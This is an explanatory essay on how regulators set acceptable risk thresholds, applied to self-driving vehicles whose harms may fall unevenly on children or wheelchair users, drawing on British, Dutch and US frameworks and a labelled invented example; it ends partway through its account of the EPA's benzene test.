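# Setting acceptable risk thresholds for AI systems whose harms fall unevenly across groups

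## What a risk threshold is, and how an average hides uneven harm

A risk threshold is a stated level of estimated risk above which an activity may not go ahead unchanged. Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear power stations and flood defences have used such thresholds for decades. Transport ministries now have to decide how much risk a self-driving vehicle may bring to a public road. The same question arises for any autonomous AI system that can injure people.

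Debate about self-driving vehicles mostly concerns whether they cause fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers. But total harm can fall while some people become less safe. For example, a vehicle's software may detect adults on foot very reliably but children or wheelchair users less reliably, and researchers have measured gaps of this kind in pedestrian-detection software. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and Widen give a deliberately extreme case in which road deaths fall by half, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They doubt that the public would accept this.

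Evidence from older industries gives some support to that doubt. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that people want stricter regulation of hazards that threaten vulnerable groups such as children, or whose risks fall on some people and benefits on others. HSE still publishes the document as the approach its inspectors use to evaluate risks.

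### The basic terms

HSE distinguishes hazard from risk, though the words mean much the same in everyday speech. A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, and a risk is the chance that the hazard will harm someone in a stated way. For example, a moving car is a hazard, and the chance that it kills a particular pedestrian this year is a risk.

Exposure is how much contact a person has with a hazard, measured in hours, miles or, for a pedestrian, road crossings. Suppose each crossing of a certain street carries a 1 in 50 million chance of death. Someone who crosses 1,000 times a year has a yearly risk of 20 in a million, and someone who crosses 250 times has a risk of 5 in a million, although the street is equally dangerous to both. Crash counts therefore mean little without a measure of exposure to divide them by. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, researchers at the self-driving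 company Waymo, point out that the public US crash reports on automated vehicles lack the necessary figures, such as miles travelled.

Specialists disagree about which denominator to use when calculating a rate of harm. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), written by an expert group advising the European Commission, proposes comparing the harm each category of road user suffers with its share of time on the road. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, prefers deaths per head of population to deaths per mile, because cheap automated travel could increase the number of miles travelled.

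Individual risk is the yearly probability that a specified source kills a specified person or harms them in some other stated way. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calculates it by multiplying the yearly probability of an accident by the probability that such an accident is fatal. If a pedestrian has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being hit by a car each year, and one in ten such collisions is fatal, the pedestrian's individual risk is 1/5,000 × 1/10, or 20 in a million per year.

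*Risk Metrics*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), defines individual risk for "a specific or hypothetical individual", so the specified person need not exist. Regulators mostly use hypothetical people, each with a fixed relation to the hazard. One of HSE's examples is a child who never leaves the house nearest a nuclear plant. HSE explains that people differ in physical make-up, abilities and age, so assessing everyone separately would take far too much work. Instead, it usually constructs at least one hypothetical person for each exposed population. Children and wheelchair users also differ from the average pedestrian in age and ability.

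The source of the risk being measured must also match the source the limit covers. In *Confusion over Risk Criteria*, Nicholls and Smith (2020) complain that analysts in the process industries often compare the risk from one accident scenario with a limit meant for a person's risk from the whole facility. Nicholls and Smith consider this comparison meaningless. The equivalent mistake with vehicles would be to compare the risk from a single manoeuvre with a limit meant for a year's exposure to the entire fleet.

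Societal risk is the risk to a whole population. Its simplest measure is the expected number of deaths per year. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a technical fault that causes one death per 100,000 cars each year. If a country has 1,000 of these cars, it can expect 0.01 deaths a year, or one per century. If it has 10 million, it can expect 100 deaths a year, although the risk to each owner is the same. *Risk Criteria* (Lewis, 2007) makes the same point about industrial sites. Two plants can impose equal individual risks on their neighbours, but the plant with more neighbours has the larger societal risk.

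The expected number of deaths per year doesn't show how large the accidents are. An installation that kills one person once in 100 years and another that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years both average 0.01 deaths a year. An F-N curve distinguishes them by plotting the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. For the first installation, F is 0.01 at N = 1 and zero for larger N, while for the second it is 0.0001 for every N from 1 to 100.

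A group rate is the yearly risk of a stated harm averaged over the members of one group. If six of a region's 200,000 cyclists die on the road in a typical year, the group rate is 30 per million. The term resembles "group risk", which Nicholls and Smith list as a synonym for societal risk. Unlike a group rate, societal risk grows with the number of people affected.

The baseline is the risk without the AI system. If human drivers kill 20 adult pedestrians per million each year, and the automated fleet that replaces them kills 5, the risk has fallen by 15 per million, to a quarter of the baseline. Choosing the baseline is harder than calculating the reduction. Koopman and Widen describe an unfair comparison between a new automated vehicle, driving on empty city streets in fair weather, and the average human driver, whose car is 12 years old and who also drives in snow, at twilight and sometimes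 drunk. Road type alone can make a large difference. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous class of road as on the safest.

Differences in equipment can also make a comparison misleading. Suppose that, over the same distance, existing cars cause 100 deaths, new cars with automatic emergency braking cause 80 when people drive them, and the same new cars cause 90 when a computer drives them. The computer-driven cars then look 10% safer than existing cars, even though automation has made the new cars 12.5% more dangerous. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

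A government can also choose a baseline stricter than current driving. *Automated vehicles* (UK Department for Transport, 2026) proposes draft principles for authorising self-driving vehicles that would measure them against a "careful and competent" human driver. This standard is higher than the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk.

Limits on individual risk in various fields run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million per year, according to TU Delft. In a town of 50,000 people who all faced exactly the permitted risk, the laxer limit would mean five expected deaths a year and the stricter one a death every 20 years. Calculation alone cannot settle which limit is right. As Lewis puts it, criteria translate numerical estimates into value judgements. HSE, whose framework weighs individual risk and societal concerns together, judges whether a risk is tolerable,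 meaning that society will live with it for the sake of a benefit, on condition that those responsible keep it under review and reduce it where practicable. A risk can be tolerable in this sense even if some of the people who bear it have not agreed to it.

### Why a small group barely moves the average

Even figures that sound individual are often averages. The usual way to express a risk, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk assessment* (1998), is as the average yearly probability of death that an activity imposes on one individual. For a population made up of several groups, that average is the sum of the group rates, each weighted by the group's share of the population:

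average risk = (share of group 1 × rate of group 1) + (share of group 2 × rate of group 2) + …

A group that makes up 1% of the population has a weight of 0.01 in the average. If its harm rate rises by 100 per million, the average rises by only 1 per million. A fall of slightly more than 1 per million among everyone else cancels that rise.

A larger group can lose out in the same way if the gains elsewhere are big enough. Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple the risk to pedestrians. In 2022, 7,522 pedestrians died on US roads. Tripling that number gives about 22,600, still little more than half of the roughly 40,000 people who die there each year. Total deaths would fall considerably, but anyone who walked and could not afford the robotaxi would be far worse off.

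### An invented city

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A city has 1,000,000 inhabitants: 840,000 adults, 150,000 children and 10,000 wheelchair users. Anyone who uses a wheelchair counts only as a wheelchair user, so the groups do not overlap. The only harm considered is the death of a pedestrian in traffic, and wheelchair users on pavements and crossings count as pedestrians. The baseline is current human driving. Design 1 is a self-driving fleet that replaces all motor traffic in the city.

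| Group | People | Yearly risk per million, human driving | Expected deaths per year | Yearly risk per million, Design 1 | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 840,000 | 20 | 16.8 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Children | 150,000 | 10 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.25 |
| Wheelchair users | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Whole city | 1,000,000 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 7.65 | 7.65 |

Design 1 cuts expected deaths by 59%, from 18.7 to 7.65 a year. Only adults benefit, with 12.6 fewer deaths a year. The risk to children rises by half, adding 0.75 deaths a year. The risk to wheelchair users triples, adding 0.8 deaths a year, or one about every 15 months. Wheelchair users are 1% of the city, but their share of deaths rises from 2% under human driving to 16% under Design 1.

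With adults and children at their Design 1 rates, the risk to wheelchair users could rise much further, to 1,225 per million, before the city as a whole stopped being safer than it was under human driving. That is about 30 times the risk wheelchair users face under human driving.

A child's risk under Design 1 is 15 per million, which is higher than before and three times an adult's, but still below the 20 per million that adults faced under human driving. A wheelchair user's risk, by contrast, is high by all three comparisons.

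Group rates are averages too, so they can also hide uneven harm. The rate for wheelchair users would still be 120 per million if 9,000 of them kept their old risk of 40 per million and the other 1,000 faced a risk of 840 per million, perhaps because the software rarely recognises their type of chair.

It is hard to tell from headline results how closely real fleets resemble Design 1. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's figures for 56.7 million miles driven in the United States up to January 2025, which show 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer for cyclists and for motorcyclists. These are large improvements, and the figures separate road users by how they travel, but they group children and wheelchair users with all other pedestrians. A 92% fall could include a threefold rise for a group that had 2% of the original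 injuries. That group's injuries would then equal 6% of the old total, and everyone else's would have to fall from 98% to 2% of it. This is arithmetically possible, but that isn't evidence that it has happened.

### What a decision on Design 1 involves

A regulator deciding whether Design 1 may operate would first have to find out who bears the risk, because real cities have no ready-made table like the one above. Then it would have to choose limits and decide which prevails when they conflict. Someone, usually the developer, would have to show that the fleet meets those limits, even for a group of 10,000 people that typically has at most one death a year. Finally, the regulator would need the means to enforce the limits both before and after the fleet starts operating.

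For the choice of limits there are four main candidates:

- Net-benefit test: the system may operate if it lowers total harm, whoever bears what remains.
- Group cap: every group's rate must stay below the same absolute upper limit.
- Parity criterion: the difference or ratio between groups' error or harm rates must stay within a stated bound.
- No-group-worse-off rule: no group's rate may rise above its own baseline.

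A regulator can adopt more than one threshold. Koopman argues that safety requirements should be separate constraints and that a vehicle should have to meet all of them, so that a very good result on one cannot make up for failure on another.

Some of these rules already appear in policy on self-driving vehicles. According to Koopman and Widen, a German government ethics commission proposed a net-benefit test in 2017, making a "positive balance of risks" compared with human driving a condition for licensing. Bonnefon and colleagues add a no-group-worse-off rule, under which no category of road user should face more risk than under conventional driving. Each new model or software update has to satisfy this rule separately. Britain's Department for Transport is less definite. It writes that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group, but its draft principle is only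 that vehicles should avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. The draft does not specify whether a rise of one half in the risk to children, in exchange for 11 fewer deaths a year, would count as disproportionate.

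## How the UK safety regulator combines individual and societal limits

Safety regulators in Britain limit both the risk to each person and the frequency of accidents that kill many people at once. The approach began with nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because the public had too little information to understand how HSE judged nuclear safety. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. In 2001 it extended the approach to all risks covered by the Health and Safety at Work Act, including those that businesses impose on the public.

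### Three criteria and three regions

HSE describes three "pure" criteria that regulators use, alone or together, to decide how far to control a risk:

- Equity: everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice this becomes a maximum risk that no individual may face, whatever the benefits of the activity.
- Utility: a safety measure is worth taking if the harm it prevents, valued in money, justifies its cost.
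- Technology: operators must use state-of-the-art controls, whatever the circumstances.

Each criterion has a weakness when used alone. An equity criterion can lead assessors to rely on unrealistic worst cases, so that they overestimate risks and demand disproportionately costly precautions. A technology criterion takes no account of cost. Applied literally, it would require furniture factories to be as clean as medicine factories. A utility criterion sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough total benefit could justify almost any danger to a few people. The net-benefit test for AI systems also lacks an upper limit, while a group cap is closer to the equity criterion.

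HSE's framework combines equity, utility and technology criteria. It divides risks into an unacceptable region at the top, a tolerable region in the middle and a broadly acceptable region at the bottom. The equity criterion governs the top region, and the utility criterion predominates in the other two. Technology criteria supplement both throughout.

| Region | Yearly individual risk of death | Consequence |
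|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Workers: above 1 in 1,000 (1,000 per million). Public: above 1 in 10,000 (100 per million) | The activity may not go ahead unless the operator reduces the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The activity may go ahead if the operator assesses the risk properly, makes it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically |
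| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, though the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precaution |

HSE describes these numbers as guidelines to interpret with common sense. Emergency crews saving lives, for example, may briefly face risks in the unacceptable region.

### Where the individual limits come from

HSE based its limit for workers on the risks they already accepted. In 1992 it observed that a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of UK workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE then reasoned that no member of the public should have to tolerate more than a tenth of that risk, or 1 in 10,000 a year, from a single large plant. This was also about the average person's yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident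 at the time.

HSE also based the lower boundary of 1 in a million on comparisons with other risks. It was close to the risk of being electrocuted at home, which does not lead people to change their behaviour. HSE adds that the yearly risk of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100, so a further 1 in a million would raise it by one part in 10,000.

Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a reactor at Hinkley Point, proposed a stricter limit for the public of 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general, but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations because they could achieve it. HSE generally held that better technology can justify a stricter standard for new plants than for old ones.

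### The limit on accidents with many deaths

HSE's only numerical criterion for societal risk treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. The criterion applies to one major industrial activity at a time, such as a cross-country pipeline or all the chemical plant a company controls at one site. It comes from a study of Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. After safety improvements there and debate in Parliament, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

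A criterion for 50 deaths does not say how often an accident may kill 10 people, or 500. Analysts usually extend it by drawing a straight line through the point on an F-N graph with logarithmic scales. With a slope of -1, the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold, so F multiplied by N is constant. At HSE's point that constant is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01, which gives the line:

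F = 0.01 / N

The line permits accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years, with 100 or more once in 10,000 years, and with 1,000 or more once in 100,000 years. An installation exactly on the line for every death toll up to 1,000 would cause about 0.075 deaths a year on average, or one every 13 years.

The slope of -1 is a convention. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, simply assumes it. The slope also contains a value judgement, because it omits the extra allowance that a steeper line would make for people's aversion to large disasters.

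The position of the line is also uncertain. In 1992 HSE described a line with the same slope that passed through 500 deaths, rather than 50, at a frequency of 1 in 5,000. That line, F = 0.1/N, is ten times as lax. HSE traced both lines to Canvey Island.

HSE warns that the societal criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The criterion was also weaker in practice than the individual limit. According to the withdrawn guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were a problem only on societal grounds, and companies were to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily.

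Under the same guidance, inspectors could accept good practice as sufficient at a chemical site if both the societal risk was broadly acceptable and no group or individual faced a relatively high risk that the operator could reasonably reduce.

### As low as reasonably practicable

An operator that meets the limits must still reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The legal test comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which the court compared the risk with the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An employer may refuse a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

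Suppose a safety measure would cut the yearly risk of death for each of a plant's 2,000 neighbours from 50 to 30 per million. It would prevent 0.04 deaths a year, or one death over 25 years. HSE's guidance valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008. If costs only had to match benefits, and death were the only harm counted, the company would have to pay up to £1.65 million for the measure. If costs became grossly disproportionate only at ten times the benefits, it would have to pay up to £16.5 million.

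No court or regulator has fixed that multiplier. HSE wrote in 1992 that the multiplier should increase with the level of risk, and its later guidance mentions 10 as a suggested upper value. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates nuclear safety in Britain, also gives no formula. In ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), a factor of 10 is the starting point for high risks, and inspectors judge each case separately.

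Because the multiplier rises with risk, preventing a death among people who already face a high risk justifies more spending than preventing one among people at low risk. HSE's guidance also allowed inspectors to raise the multiplier near hospitals or large numbers of children or elderly people, who may be harder to evacuate and more vulnerable to the hazard. A vulnerable group could therefore receive more protection without having its own limit.

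Most decisions do not involve such a calculation. HSE expects operators to follow established good practice as a minimum, whatever the estimated risk. For example, a machine that needs a guard must have one however briefly anyone uses it. Under HSE's guidance, operators with higher risks must then explain what more they could do and why they have not done it. Being unable to pay for a measure is not a valid reason for omitting it.

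The duty also excludes some risks outside a company's control, which affects claims about overall benefit. HSE gives the example of a railway company that raises its fares. Some passengers may switch to cars, which are more dangerous, but the company does not have to include their risk in its assessment because it cannot control how people choose to travel. HSE considers this a question for government.

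### Hypothetical people and real ones

An individual limit is of no use until someone decides whose risk to calculate. Besides saving work, the hypothetical people that HSE uses let a regulator act before anyone real is exposed. The method amounts to five steps:

1. List the populations exposed to the hazard and the ways in which it could harm them.
2. For each population, construct at least one person with a fixed location, way of life and length of exposure.
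3. Calculate that person's risk. At a chemical or nuclear plant, this means estimating how likely each type of failure is, what it would release, how much would reach the person and what harm that would do, then adding up the results.
4. Compare the risks with the limits and choose precautions that protect all the hypothetical people.
5. Check that the real people exposed fit the profiles, and strengthen the precautions for those who do not.

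An assessment needs several hypothetical people because no single person is the most exposed to every kind of harm. HSE gives three examples for a nuclear plant. The first is a child who never leaves the nearest house and is exposed to direct radiation from normal operation. The second is a person who regularly eats the largest plausible amount of the local food most affected by the plant's discharges. The third stays at the point of highest dose throughout an accidental release, in the weather that makes exposure worst. The assessor has to justify each profile for the particular plant and its surroundings.

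Few real people live like the hypothetical person, so the calculated risks are deliberately higher than most people's. In 1992 HSE estimated that even someone living quite near a nuclear power station had a far lower risk of dying from an accident than the hypothetical person. The calculated risks show whether precautions are strong enough, but multiplying them by the number of neighbours does not predict how many will die.

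The risk is calculated for a hypothetical worker who does the job for a period fixed in advance. This also means that an employer can't lower the calculated risk by regularly replacing staff, which would reduce each worker's exposure without making the job any safer.

An assessor calculates a hypothetical person's risk for one set of circumstances, whereas a group rate averages over many. If the assessor chooses the most exposed member of a group, the calculation can reveal a danger that the group's average hides. But a badly chosen profile can also hide danger. HSE notes that limits on workplace chemicals often assume a person in good health who works exactly 40 hours a week. That profile is a poor guide to the risk for a worker with a lung disease.

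The fifth step is meant to cover such cases. If real people do not fit the profile, HSE expects the employer to change the precautions to protect them too. HSE gives the examples of colour-blind workers, where safety depends on telling colours apart, and workers who cannot read or understand instructions. The employer cannot argue that the precautions were adequate for the hypothetical person.

### Planning advice for schools, hospitals and old people's homes

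HSE applies stricter risk limits when it advises planning authorities on proposals to build near hazardous chemical plants. Refusing permission for a new building costs much less than making an existing site safer. Under the criteria HSE described in 2001, it advised against most significant housing developments where the yearly individual risk was above 10 in a million, a tenth of the general limit for the public. Below 1 in a million, it raised no safety objection. Between the two, it looked more closely at the size of the development, the number of residents, how vulnerable they were and how long they would be exposed.

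HSE applied different criteria to schools, hospitals and old people's homes, where the hypothetical person was more vulnerable. Its 1992 text gives a lower boundary of 1 in 3 million, rather than 1 in a million, for developments with a high proportion of very susceptible people.

The planning figures refer to the yearly chance of receiving at least a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast pressure or toxic gas, whereas the general limits refer to the yearly chance of death. A dangerous dose could kill susceptible people and would severely distress or injure most others. The 2001 text at one point calls the planning figures risks of death, but HSE's later guidance for chemical sites distinguishes the two measures. Defining harm this way avoids estimating how likely each kind of person is to die from the same exposure. It also means that the figure of 10 in a million for housing is not directly comparable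 with the limit of 100 in a million for the public.

HSE also considered vulnerable people in its criteria for ordinary housing. In 1992 it treated the risk as substantial wherever 25 or more people would live above the upper boundary, because a group of that size would probably include at least one highly susceptible person.

Planning advice also shows why an individual limit cannot replace a societal one. A chemical plant adds very little to the yearly risk of each shopper at a nearby supermarket, because shoppers don't stay long. But the supermarket is full of people, so a major accident would harm many at once. HSE accounted for this by treating other buildings as equivalent to a number of houses. A shop with 100 people in it at busy times counted as ten houses, as did a hotel with 25 people.

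### Low averages that hide unfair risks

HSE acknowledges that its individual limits "rarely bite". It set them for the activities whose risks are hardest to control, and most industries stay well below them. In 1999/2000 the death rate among construction workers was 1 in 21,438, about one twenty-first of the limit for workers.

The other reason is that societal concerns often play a far greater role in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable. HSE uses this term to include both the frequency of large accidents and unfair effects on vulnerable groups, even when the average risk is quite low.

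HSE uses gas as an example. Between 1994 and 1999, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide poisoning from gas killed an average of 1 in 1,510,000 people in Great Britain each year, below the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million. But some landlords skipped simple safety checks on heating systems to save money, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded by taking enforcement action against landlords and publicising annual checks. It wrote that such concerns in effect "override averaged numerical considerations".

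Even a separate rate for the tenants might not have exceeded the limit. HSE does not give their rate, but if 1% of the population lived with neglected gas heating and suffered half of all gas deaths, their risk would be about 33 per million a year. That is 50 times the national average but only a third of the limit for the public. In this example, the case for action would come from the ALARP duty, because a safety check is cheap, and from the unfairness of the risk.

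Unfairness is the least precise part of the framework. HSE has no numerical threshold for it and notes that there are no generally agreed weights for comparing deaths, such as that of a child with that of an elderly person. This part of the framework may therefore help children more than a group whose deaths attract little public attention.

Sometimes the regulator protects a vulnerable group by keeping it away from the hazard. The regulations on lead ban people under 18 and women of reproductive capacity from certain jobs in smelting and battery manufacture. HSE cites this as one of very few outright bans based on societal concerns. Excluding the group is workable in a factory but not on a public road, which its members have as much right to use as anyone else.

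### Changes since 2001

ONR wrote in 2024 that its framework complements the 2001 document and does not replace or contradict it. For nuclear sites, ONR still considers a hypothetical member of the public with the highest exposure, such as someone living on the site boundary. Its societal risk target covers accidents that could kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually.

The test of gross disproportion is more contested. The government-commissioned *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025) restates it as part of the current legal duty. But in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (2025), the lawyer Lloyd Nail points out that a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute's wording. If courts adopted that view, operators might be able to refuse precautions whose cost only moderately exceeded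 their benefit.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that the taskforce also wanted the government, rather than individual regulators, to define a national standard for tolerable risk. The government accepted the review's recommendations in principle and issued nine principles on applying ALARP and a similar environmental test, according to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future* (2025). In March 2026, the government told the UK Parliament that an independent expert panel would review how regulators and the nuclear industry interpret the tolerability framework.

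Some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September 2026 (Wangmo, 2026, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). ONR is meanwhile revising the principles its inspectors use to assess nuclear safety cases, with publication expected in December 2026, according to a notice reproduced in nuclear-news (2026, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*).

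## How other regulators combine the two limits

The Netherlands also limits both individual and societal risk around hazardous sites. Its limits are much stricter than Britain's, but only the limit on individual risk is binding. Other regulators combine the two limits differently, which affects how much protection a small or vulnerable group receives.

### Dutch hazardous sites: a limit and a guide value

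Dutch law protects people near chemical plants and similar sites mainly by keeping buildings at a distance. The figures are in *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (Overheid.nl, 2024), a decree under the Environment and Planning Act, which took effect on 1 January 2024. It defines individual risk by location as the yearly chance that an accident at the site would kill an unprotected person who never left a given spot. Municipal plans must keep this risk at or below 1 in a million for most homes and for other buildings the decree classes as vulnerable.

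This is a hundredth of HSE's general risk limit for the public. HSE's planning figure for housing, 10 in a million, is a closer comparison, though it covers dangerous doses and not only deaths.

Because risk is defined by location, planners can draw the 1-in-a-million line on a map without knowing who lives there. For many common activities, the decree specifies a distance.

For less vulnerable buildings, 1 in a million is a default value that the authority may depart from if it gives reasons. The explanatory note to a draft amendment, *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026), links the difference between limits and defaults to how vulnerable the people in the buildings are.

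Dutch regulators call societal risk "group risk" and count only accidents that kill ten or more people. Their traditional guide value is a line on an F-N graph:

F = 0.001 / N²

The line passes through 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, 100 deaths once in 10 million years and 1,000 deaths once in a billion years. Because N is squared, the frequency falls a hundredfold whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold, whereas on the British line it falls only tenfold. The Dutch line therefore treats one accident that kills 100 people as equally bad as 100 accidents that kill 10 people each, although the smaller accidents would kill ten times as many people in total.

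At 50 deaths, the Dutch line gives a frequency of 0.001/2,500 a year, or once in 2.5 million years. HSE's criterion is once in 5,000 years, 500 times as frequent. The gap widens with the size of the accident, from a factor of 100 at ten deaths to 10,000 at 1,000 deaths.

However, the two lines have different purposes. HSE treats a risk above its criterion as intolerable. The Dutch minister who defined the guide value in 1993 meant officials to weigh it when deciding whether a development was acceptable. South Holland's provincial executive recounts this history in *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (Gedeputeerde staten van Zuid-Holland, 2023). It adds that, according to the 2024 decree's explanatory notes, the line can remain a reference but is not a limit.

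The 2024 reform also made the calculation less important. Before then, authorities compared the calculated group risk with the guide value and had to justify their decisions, according to the legal website Omgevingsweb. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, describes "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic gas as a replacement for group risk. These are the areas a serious accident could affect. The boundary of a fire attention area, for example, is where heat radiation would reach 10 kilowatts per square metre.

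The decree is less drastic than NIPV's wording suggests. Inside an attention area, a municipality must still take account of the chance that an accident kills ten or more people. It can do this without an F-N curve, by allowing no vulnerable buildings there, by ensuring that measures protect the occupants, or by limiting how many people are present or for how long.

Some authorities have kept the calculation anyway. Rotterdam's policy of February 2026, published in Gemeenteblad (2026), still uses the guide value to identify raised group risk. In South Holland, a permit application that exceeds the guide value goes through further steps:

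1. The province recalculates the risk without the employees of certain neighbouring hazardous businesses.
2. If the result is still too high, the province calculates it again with additional safety measures and the design that has the lowest group risk.
3. If that also fails, the provincial executive decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The first step can lower the figure without making anyone safer. In return, the permit must require the applicant to keep neighbouring businesses informed, so that their workers are better able to reach safety. If the company uses the best available techniques, the province does not insist that an existing raised risk fall below the guide value. It aims to keep the risk from growing.

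### Dutch flood defences: the strictest result governs

The same decree sets standards for flood defences. In Omgevingsweb's *Geconsolideerde versie Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving*, each section of the main dikes has a maximum yearly probability of failing in a way that kills people or causes substantial economic damage. The government derived these probabilities from three considerations:

- Individual risk: by 2050, nobody living behind the main dikes should have a yearly risk of dying in a flood above 1 in 100,000.
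- Costs and benefits: the government should strengthen a dike until further work would cost more than the harm it prevented.
- Group risk: a dike needs extra strength where one flood could kill a very large number of people.

Whichever gives the lowest failure probability determines the standard. For the individual limit, the calculation is:

individual risk = probability of flooding × share of people who do not evacuate × probability that someone who stays dies

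Suppose half the residents of a low-lying area would leave in time, and a flood would kill 1% of those who stayed. Each resident's yearly risk of death is then the yearly probability of flooding multiplied by 0.005. To keep that risk within a limit of 1 in 100,000, the dike may fail at most once in 500 years on average. If the area contains a city, a flood would destroy so much property that costs and benefits might justify a dike that fails only once in 3,000 years. The stricter standard applies, and each resident's risk falls to about 1.7 in a million per year.

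If the area contains only a few farms, a cost-benefit analysis might justify only a dike that fails once in 200 years. The individual limit is stricter, so the standard is once in 500 years. The limit therefore protects people who are too few, and own too little, for the total benefit to justify the expense.

Taking the strictest result is simple here because all three considerations limit the same quantity, the failure probability of a dike, and a stronger dike reduces the risk to everyone behind it. This method doesn't help when making one group safer makes another less safe.

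The flood limit is ten times as high as the limit for hazardous sites, so Dutch law allows a household to face more risk from a river than from a chemical plant. The law sets these limits for each source separately, not for a person's total risk.

### US rocket launches: both limits bind

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space launches in the United States, makes both kinds of limit a condition of flight. eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the federal government's online text of the rules as they stood in August 2026, allows an operator to launch only if the risk to the public meets both these limits:

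- Collective risk: at most 0.0001 expected casualties per launch among all members of the public.
- Individual risk: at most a 1 in a million chance per launch that any particular member of the public becomes a casualty.

A casualty is a death or a serious injury. The FAA's *AC 450.101-1*, an advisory circular for operators, confirms that all risks to the public must meet the criteria before flight.

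Two invented cases show why both limits are necessary. In the first, 5,000 people watch a launch from a beach, and each has a 3 in 100 million chance of becoming a casualty. That is only 3% of the individual limit, but the expected number of casualties is 0.00015, which exceeds the collective limit of 0.0001. In the second, the only person at risk is a farmer under the flight path, who has a 5 in a million chance of becoming a casualty. The expected number of casualties is only a twentieth of the collective limit, but the farmer's risk is five times the individual limit.

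The totals depend on whom the FAA counts. It excludes people in aircraft from the collective limit, but applies a separate criterion to the chance that dangerous debris hits their aircraft. People working on neighbouring operations have separate limits, set at twice the public's collective limit and ten times its individual limit. An earlier version of the rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 417.107*, also excluded people on ships from the public total.

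Both limits apply to each launch separately, so they do not cap the risk over a year. If 100 launches a year each exposed the same neighbour to the maximum allowed risk, that person's yearly chance of death or serious injury would be about 100 in a million.

The FAA also requires operators to protect against rare accidents with severe consequences. Operators can do this by showing that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened, by demonstrating that the vehicle is sufficiently reliable, or by being ready to abort the flight.

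Aborting a rocket flight can transfer risk from some people to others. Destroying the rocket may protect a town further along its path but drop debris on people below. The FAA requires operators to design their abort limits so that an abort doesn't increase the collective risk compared with letting the rocket continue. Operators therefore base the choice on total harm, but the individual risk limit still applies to the launch as a whole.

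### US air pollution: an individual ceiling, then a head count

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a two-step test for toxic pollutants that industrial plants release into the air. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA first sets standards based on available control technology. It later reviews the remaining risk and tightens the standards if necessary. The test for this review comes from the EPA's 1989 rule on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. Congress referred to that rule in the 1990 amendments to the Act.

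A federal appeals court had shaped the test two years earlier in a case about vinyl chloride. It held that the EPA must decide what level of risk is acceptable without considering cost, and may consider cost only when adding a margin of safety. In 1988 the EPA asked for comments on four ways to judge acceptability: case by case, a limit of one expected cancer case a year, an individual limit of 1 in 10,000, or an individual limit of 1 in a million. The final rule combined elements of these:

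1. The EPA presumes that a risk is acceptable if the most exposed person's lifetime chance of cancer is no higher than about 1 in 10,000. It also considers other evidence, such as the expected number of cases, so this figure is not a rigid line.
2. It then tries to bring as many people as possible below about 1 in a million, taking account of cost and technical feasibility.

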